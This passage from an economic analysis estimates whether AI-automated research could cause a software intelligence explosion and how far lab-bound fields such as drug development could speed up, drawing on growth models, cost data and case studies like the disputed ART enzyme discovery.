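| Source of the estimate | Weight | Yearly efficiency growth | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of running language models, adjusted for hardware | 1/2 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training of language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training of image recognition models | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
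| The part of language model progress that doesn't depend on scale | 1/6 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and on its own it would rule out an explosion. It is probably too strict, because it excludes the value of scale-dependent inventions to a company that already owns many chips. The price data are closer to what the model needs, but they cover only a few openly available AI models between April 2024 and November 2025.

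The capability estimate also rests on limited evidence. Tadepalli's data include measured completion times for 96 tasks. Only 15 of these took people longer than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. The simulations' median for capability returns is 2.01, well below 3.45, because the ranges for σ and for the distribution of task lengths extend further below their central values than above them.

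Tadepalli writes that the 49 per cent is "not the probability of an SIE" (software intelligence explosion). The largest omission from his model is compute for anything except running AI researchers, so the 49 per cent does not account for bottlenecks from experiments that need chips or training runs that have to grow.

As a rough calculation, suppose that experiments have two thirds of the weight in research and that σ between experiments and thinking is 1. Experimental compute has grown faster than staff, so including it raises the past growth of research effort to about 1.15 log units a year and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. On a fixed stock of chips, only the thinking, with the remaining third of the weight, can grow, which reduces the returns to 0.27. To reach 1, the threshold for self-sustaining progress, software efficiency would have to improve about thirtyfold a year instead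 of 2.5-fold. The reduction would be smaller if, as Davidson argues, better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

The model also leaves out two developments that would favour an explosion. In it, AI never takes over every research task, and an AI with better judgement than any person counts only as a cheaper worker. Its results therefore apply to a period of partial automation. Tadepalli also calculates where the process would lead if recent trends continued, whereas the 0.56 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures describes feedback in 2026, when people still did much of the work.

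### Dividing research among millions of workers

Even with enough chips for experiments, a company might not be able to use all its automated researchers. In the Epoch AI report *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that adding workers speeds up research only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

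This develops an objection that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits to him. The objection is that a constant λ overstates how much very large numbers of researchers can add. He gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process.

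He therefore adds an input called parallelisation technology, which covers the tools and methods that let many researchers work at once. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, on which engineers could test many changes simultaneously, and systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods can absorb.

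The growth model shows how fast these methods would have to improve. Suppose that research consists only of thinking and that the amount of effort it can absorb rises in proportion to A^p. If p is 1 or more, the limit grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers and never holds them back for long. If p is lower and the limit binds,

growth of A = constant × A^(λp − β)

so progress accelerates only if p is above β/λ, which equals 1/r. With r at 1.2, p has to be above 0.83. At p = 0.9, each doubling of software takes about 5 per cent less time than the one before, compared with 11 per cent less when the limit doesn't bind (taking λ as 1). If p is exactly 0.83, automation can raise the growth rate, but the rate then stays constant. These correspond to Trammell's three cases, which are an explosion, a slower explosion and steady growth.

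Nobody has measured p. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when AI replaces people, because copies of a model can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to train AI researchers whose thinking varies more than people's does, although today's models vary much less.

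Some calculations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish, so adding more chips doesn't necessarily shorten the run, although faster chips or better methods would.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe gives an early indication of how additional AI labour performs. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for speed competitions. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Each 1 per cent improvement by human contributors cost about $2,500, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The curve of the agents' progress against spending comes from a single run, and the agents may have stalled because they lacked ability, not because the work was hard to divide.

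Trammell proposes a test to better distinguish these explanations. Researchers would give the same problem to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period, and see at what size additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. They would then improve the agents' coordination tools and measure how much that size changes. His argument concerns only the number of researchers, so more intelligent AI could still speed up progress after adding researchers stopped helping.

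### What AI companies report about their own acceleration

AI companies report rapid gains from using their own systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic found that each engineer added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark also compared research decisions by people and by Claude. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

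Anthropic has since tried to measure how much of its research AI does. According to Tadepalli, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's work on models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development says that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

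These figures are good evidence that AI does much more of the work than it did a year earlier, but weaker evidence about the speed of progress. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and AI may take over a quarter of the work without speeding up the rest. The companies also have a commercial interest in showing that their products are useful.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, on standard research tests, AI models generally do better than people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. These tests leave out much of the work of training a large model.

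Even if reports of faster progress were accurate, they would not show that software can sustain it without more computing power, because the companies' computing power was growing too. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift in a survey about 14 months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Anthropic's research compute grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's AI computing capacity, it also rose about fourfold in that time. If thinking and experiments are weighted equally, the added compute would have raised research effort by as much as the reported uplift did.

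To separate the two effects, outsiders would need to know how much compute the companies used for research and for training each model. Cunningham and colleagues found that estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024, the period in which AI began to do a substantial part of the research.

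## How much physical research could speed up in existing laboratories

An AI company can move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but a chemistry laboratory can't convert extra thinking into instruments. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that AI can design, build and test software thousands of times without touching the physical world, whereas tests in drug discovery and chip-making need physical processes that AI can't repeat digitally. With today's instruments and technicians, the speed-up from unlimited thinking in such fields depends on how much of the work is thinking and how well more thinking can substitute for scarce experiments.

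### What laboratories spend their money on

Figures from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics give a rough split for American companies in 2022. The table separates manufacturers from all other industries, including software. Pay includes company shares and temporary staff.

| Share of research spending | Manufacturing | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 61.0% | 76.9% |
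| Materials and supplies | 9.7% | 3.0% |
| Equipment, leases and depreciation | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Everything else | 22.7% | 13.9% |

The equipment share is almost the same in both columns. Manufacturers spend relatively more on materials and on a large remainder, most of which falls under "other" in the survey. Counting only machines would therefore miss most of the difference between physical research and other research.

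If thinking became unlimited and everything else stayed fixed, the CES formula would give these ceilings on research effort, R:

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, if all pay buys thinking | 2.6 | 43 |
| Manufacturing, if a quarter of pay buys manual work | 1.8 | 12 |
| Other industries, if all pay buys thinking | 4.3 | 350 |
| Other industries, if a quarter of pay buys manual work | 2.4 | 31 |

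The quarter is only an illustration, since the accounts don't separate a technician's pipetting from a chemist's planning, but at σ = 0.8 it cuts the manufacturing ceiling by almost three quarters. In an Epoch AI essay on broad automation, Erdil and Barnett had the AI model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only reasoning, those that need complex computer work, and those that need someone to be present. They concluded that much of research involves physical manipulation. This is some evidence that manual work matters, but a language model's sorting of task descriptions doesn't show how many hours researchers spend on each task.

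Some companies do research without owning much equipment. NCSES's *Domestic R&D costs, by selected industry and type of cost* shows that American companies with fewer than ten employees spent about a sixth of their research money in 2023 paying others to do research. AI researchers could similarly rent laboratories, which would give them access to equipment but wouldn't increase the total amount available.

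The spread of AI may also change the capital share. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* treats the high capital intensity of deep learning as good for growth, because investment in capital makes each scientist more productive. If capital is fixed, however, a larger capital share lowers the ceiling on how much research can speed up. The two conclusions are compatible because much of the new capital would be computers, which companies are buying quickly, but more computers don't relieve a shortage of microscopes unless simulation can replace some of the microscopes' work.

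### When some research tasks stay slow

Industry-wide cost shares don't show the separate steps of a research project. Benjamin Jones (2025) models those steps directly in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones are different economists, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Philippe Aghion.

His research tasks complement one another and go to machines wherever that is cheaper, as in Charles Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, but a laboratory divides a fixed budget among them. "Machines" include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. If some tasks become infinitely productive and the others don't change, then

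rise in pace = (1 / cost share of the unchanged tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

Benjamin Jones mostly uses a σ of 0.5 between tasks, which makes the exponent 2. He puts the non-labour share of research spending at about a third. If every machine became infinitely productive at its present tasks, people's tasks would still make up the other two thirds, and research would go (3/2)² = 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need instruments, buildings or materials, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

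Larger gains require AI to take over people's tasks too. If it took over a quarter of them and all machines were infinitely productive, research would go four times as fast, and if it took over over 90 per cent, 225 times. Those figures assume unlimited productivity from laboratory instruments, such as microscopes, as well as from AI. They also assume that the laboratory can spend the money it saves on cognitive work to buy instruments and hire technicians, where these are still scarce. If it can't, the exponent falls by one, to σ/(1−σ), as in the earlier ceiling formula.

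The next table applies both changes to his example.

| People's tasks that AI takes over | All machines perfect, budget fixed | Half of machine tasks unchanged, budget fixed | Half of machine tasks unchanged, equipment and staff fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 | 4.3 |
| All | no limit | 36 | 6 |

Benjamin Jones finds that AI has to take over about half of people's tasks to speed up research tenfold. If half of the machine tasks stay unchanged, AI has to take over 78 per cent of people's tasks. If equipment and staff are fixed as well, even automating all of people's tasks gives only a sixfold speed-up. The last column is slightly too strict while people remain in the laboratory, because researchers who are no longer needed for planning could help with the bench work.

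The result depends heavily on σ. At σ = 0.8, the sixfold limit in the last row would be about 1,300-fold. Benjamin Jones bases his value on a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how inputs combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that the inputs were complements in every field, with a median σ close to 0.5. The inputs they varied were people, so the study is good evidence about how strong and weak colleagues combine in a team, but only indirect evidence about how cognitive labour combines with laboratory equipment.

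He also argues from experience. Inverting a large matrix by hand for a regression would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics hasn't sped up to match. A low σ would explain this, but so would calculation having started as a small share of research costs. If that share had been 1 per cent and calculation became a trillion times more productive, even σ = 1 would predict a speed-up of only about a third.

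All these multiples describe the initial effect of better AI. If ideas in a field get harder to find, the pace then falls back. Benjamin Jones adds that a speed-up far short of tenfold would still matter a great deal over time. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year would make people in 150 years about 50 times as rich as today.

### How long a drug would still take

A σ of 0.5 is exactly right for a process whose stages must follow one another. Eliminating a two-year stage saves only two years, however good the work that made it possible. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

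Drug development comes close to such a process. Researchers identify a mutation that drives a cancer, work out what the affected protein does, and look for a compound that disrupts it without too many side effects. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. The table uses round, illustrative lengths for these stages, in years.

| Stage | Today | Thinking takes no time | Laboratories, clinics and staff are also abundant |
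|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and planning | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Making and testing compounds | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recruiting patients | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Treating and observing patients | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Analysis and regulatory review | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 6 |

If thinking were instant, developing the drug would still take 77 per cent of the time, making it about 1.3 times as fast. The precise lengths hardly matter, because removing only the thinking would make the process ten times as fast only if thinking took up 90 per cent of the time today.

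More equipment helps where people or samples are waiting for it. A second instrument lets a laboratory test two compounds at once, and adding clinics to a trial lets doctors recruit patients sooner. But if the doctors need to know whether a tumour returns within two years, they have to wait two years. The chemist with the new battery electrolyte has both problems. Robots and new factories could supply more racks of test cells sooner, which would let her try more electrolytes at a time, but each cell would still need months of charging and discharging.

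Better thinking can sometimes help researchers shorten even these waits by finding an early sign of the result. If a blood test after three months reliably predicted whether a tumour would return, a trial could end much sooner. Researchers would first have to show that the test predicts the outcome, which takes at least one long trial or good records from old ones.

AI could also increase the number of drugs that a fixed set of clinics produces without shortening the time each drug takes. Suppose that one in ten compounds entering trials succeeds. If AI could identify that one in advance, the same clinics could deliver ten times as many drugs. This is the most promising way for cognitive labour to replace research capital in medicine. It helps less when each drug depends on what was learned from the last, because the trials still take as long as before.

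### Getting more out of each experiment

Protein design shows how large the saving can be at a single stage. Designers look for proteins that bind to a chosen target, and a laboratory has to test whether they do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two of the company's models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement after the first instructions, and that more than 20 per cent of the designs bound. The rate ranged from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others.

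In *Arc Discoveries*, Patrick Collison reports a similar success rate for antibodies. Germinal, a design method from the Arc Institute, which he helped to found, succeeds up to 22 per cent of the time. He says laboratories could then screen perhaps a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one design that works, a laboratory has to test about 3,000 if one in a thousand works, but only 14 if 20 per cent do.

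For this stage, that is equivalent to having about 200 times as much equipment. Both reports come from interested parties, and Anthropic mostly chose targets that other researchers had already studied extensively, so unfamiliar proteins may be harder. Finding a molecule that binds to its target is also only an early step in developing a drug. In the illustrative timetable, if making and testing compounds took no time, the total would fall from ten years to seven.

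AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, saved experiments on a larger scale, because biologists can now look up a predicted structure instead of spending months working it out in the laboratory. The Innovative Genomics Institute describes how Jennifer Doudna and colleagues combined AlphaFold's structures with older software to find previously unknown enzymes of the Cas13 family, which belong to the CRISPR systems that bacteria use against viruses. Biologists had usually looked for such enzymes by comparing amino acid sequences.

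But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had determined by experiment over several decades. Its predictions need little new spending on equipment or labour because other people had already paid to produce the training data. AI could make similar predictions in other fields that have large, reliable collections of results. Where nobody has measured enough examples, as with the long-term effects of most new compounds in people, someone has to run the experiments first. Benjamin Jones cites AlphaFold as a radical improvement in one important task that has not, by itself, sped up drug design very much.

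### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had found a novel enzyme system in old data, work that then needed a laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the biology group that the company had formed that spring to find out whether AI could speed up such discoveries. Anthropic built the group its own laboratory because it expects AI and people to work together at every step.

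Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that researchers told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting, uncharacterised reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from RNA. About 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20. One copy noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside an enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, measured the gaps, and checked whether the literature already described the pattern. Anthropic named the system ART.

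The company's scientists then made the system in the laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. They did not yet know what ART does, and other scientists had not yet reviewed the work. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the search would have taken an expert weeks or months, and people carried out all the experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the finding preliminary and said a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system.

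Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the discovery was. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that he says the finding matches their work. In The Insider's Russian account of the dispute, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them for training. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists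 had no access to them.

The estimated speed-up depends on how this dispute is resolved. If Claude found ART from public data alone, a search that might have taken months took less than a day. But if Mestre's unpublished work reached the model, researchers in Copenhagen had already done part of the thinking over several years. Even if Anthropic's account is right, comparing 21 hours with four years would be misleading, because the Copenhagen group did more than search a database.

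The Insider also reports that, according to Mestre, his group had analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI retrieved by itself. Both groups were therefore learning more from an existing experiment. AI can do a great deal of this work without new equipment, because public databases hold far more results than biologists have had time to study. Finding out what ART does, however, requires laboratory tests. More copies of Claude can suggest functions and design the tests, but each round of testing still takes time.

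### Running instruments without technicians

Automation could make up for a shortage of laboratory workers even if nobody bought more instruments. A microscope that people use for 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128. If robots could load samples and run it around the clock, it would do up to 4.2 times as much work. The gain would be smaller for instruments that already run overnight, and zero for battery test cells that are always charging or discharging.

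In an automated laboratory, an AI system could also shorten the delay between experiments by seeing each result at once and choosing the next experiment within seconds. This saves the most time in work with many short experiments. A day's delay after each test takes up nearly all the time in a series of one-hour tests, but very little of it in a series of six-month tests.

Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with very little human help, but the enzyme work is not evidence that it can. Hindustan Times reports only that Amodei did not rule out Claude operating the equipment one day. To compare an automated laboratory with an ordinary one, researchers would have to measure useful results per instrument per week, with time spent on repairs and failed runs included. Counting the samples a robot handles would not be enough, because a robot can quickly repeat a badly chosen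 experiment.

### Mathematics as the opposite case

Mathematics needs hardly any equipment. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not made public (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. OpenAI has said the results without such a proof could contain errors.

Checking therefore plays the same role here as testing does in a laboratory. If an expert needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take one person about 28 years. Even with a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. But checking is mostly thinking, so AI can do more of it as it improves, whereas no amount of AI labour would shorten a two-year wait to see whether a tumour returns.

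This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that theoretical fields could advance much faster than experimental ones. Benjamin Jones also expects enormous gains in fields where nearly every task is cognitive, such as pure mathematics.

### What a sustained tenfold speed-up would require

In the earlier calculation with MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, a century of progress in a decade required research capital, K, to grow about 190-fold at σ = 0.5. Better experiments and longer running hours can count towards this growth because they get more research out of the same equipment. Protein screening may already have achieved a gain of that size, but it is only one stage of research. Animal tests, clinical trials, pilot plants and every other costly stage would need similar gains, or they would limit overall progress.

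Many of these gains also have limits. A hit rate of 20 per cent can rise at most fivefold, and an instrument can't run for more than 168 hours a week. To sustain a tenfold pace for ten years, AI would have to keep finding new ways to save experiments after using up the obvious ones. At σ = 0.8, K would have to grow only 6.5-fold, and improvements like those in protein design could plausibly supply much of that growth if they spread widely. These cases don't show which value of σ is right, because each describes a single task that suited AI well.

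Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody has estimated how long particular technologies would take to develop with abundant AI workers. It proposes choosing one technology, specifying how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and working out the time and resources needed. The only public example it identifies is Damon Binder's analysis of solar power built by robots.

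Theory can show that a technology is possible long before anyone builds it. In 1903, as Epoch AI recounts, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. With millions of AI engineers, much of the design work in those years might have taken days, but they would still have had to build engines, fire them on test stands and find out why some exploded. Estimating how quickly AI could develop a new drug or battery would require a list of the physical tests involved, how long each would take and which could run at the same time.
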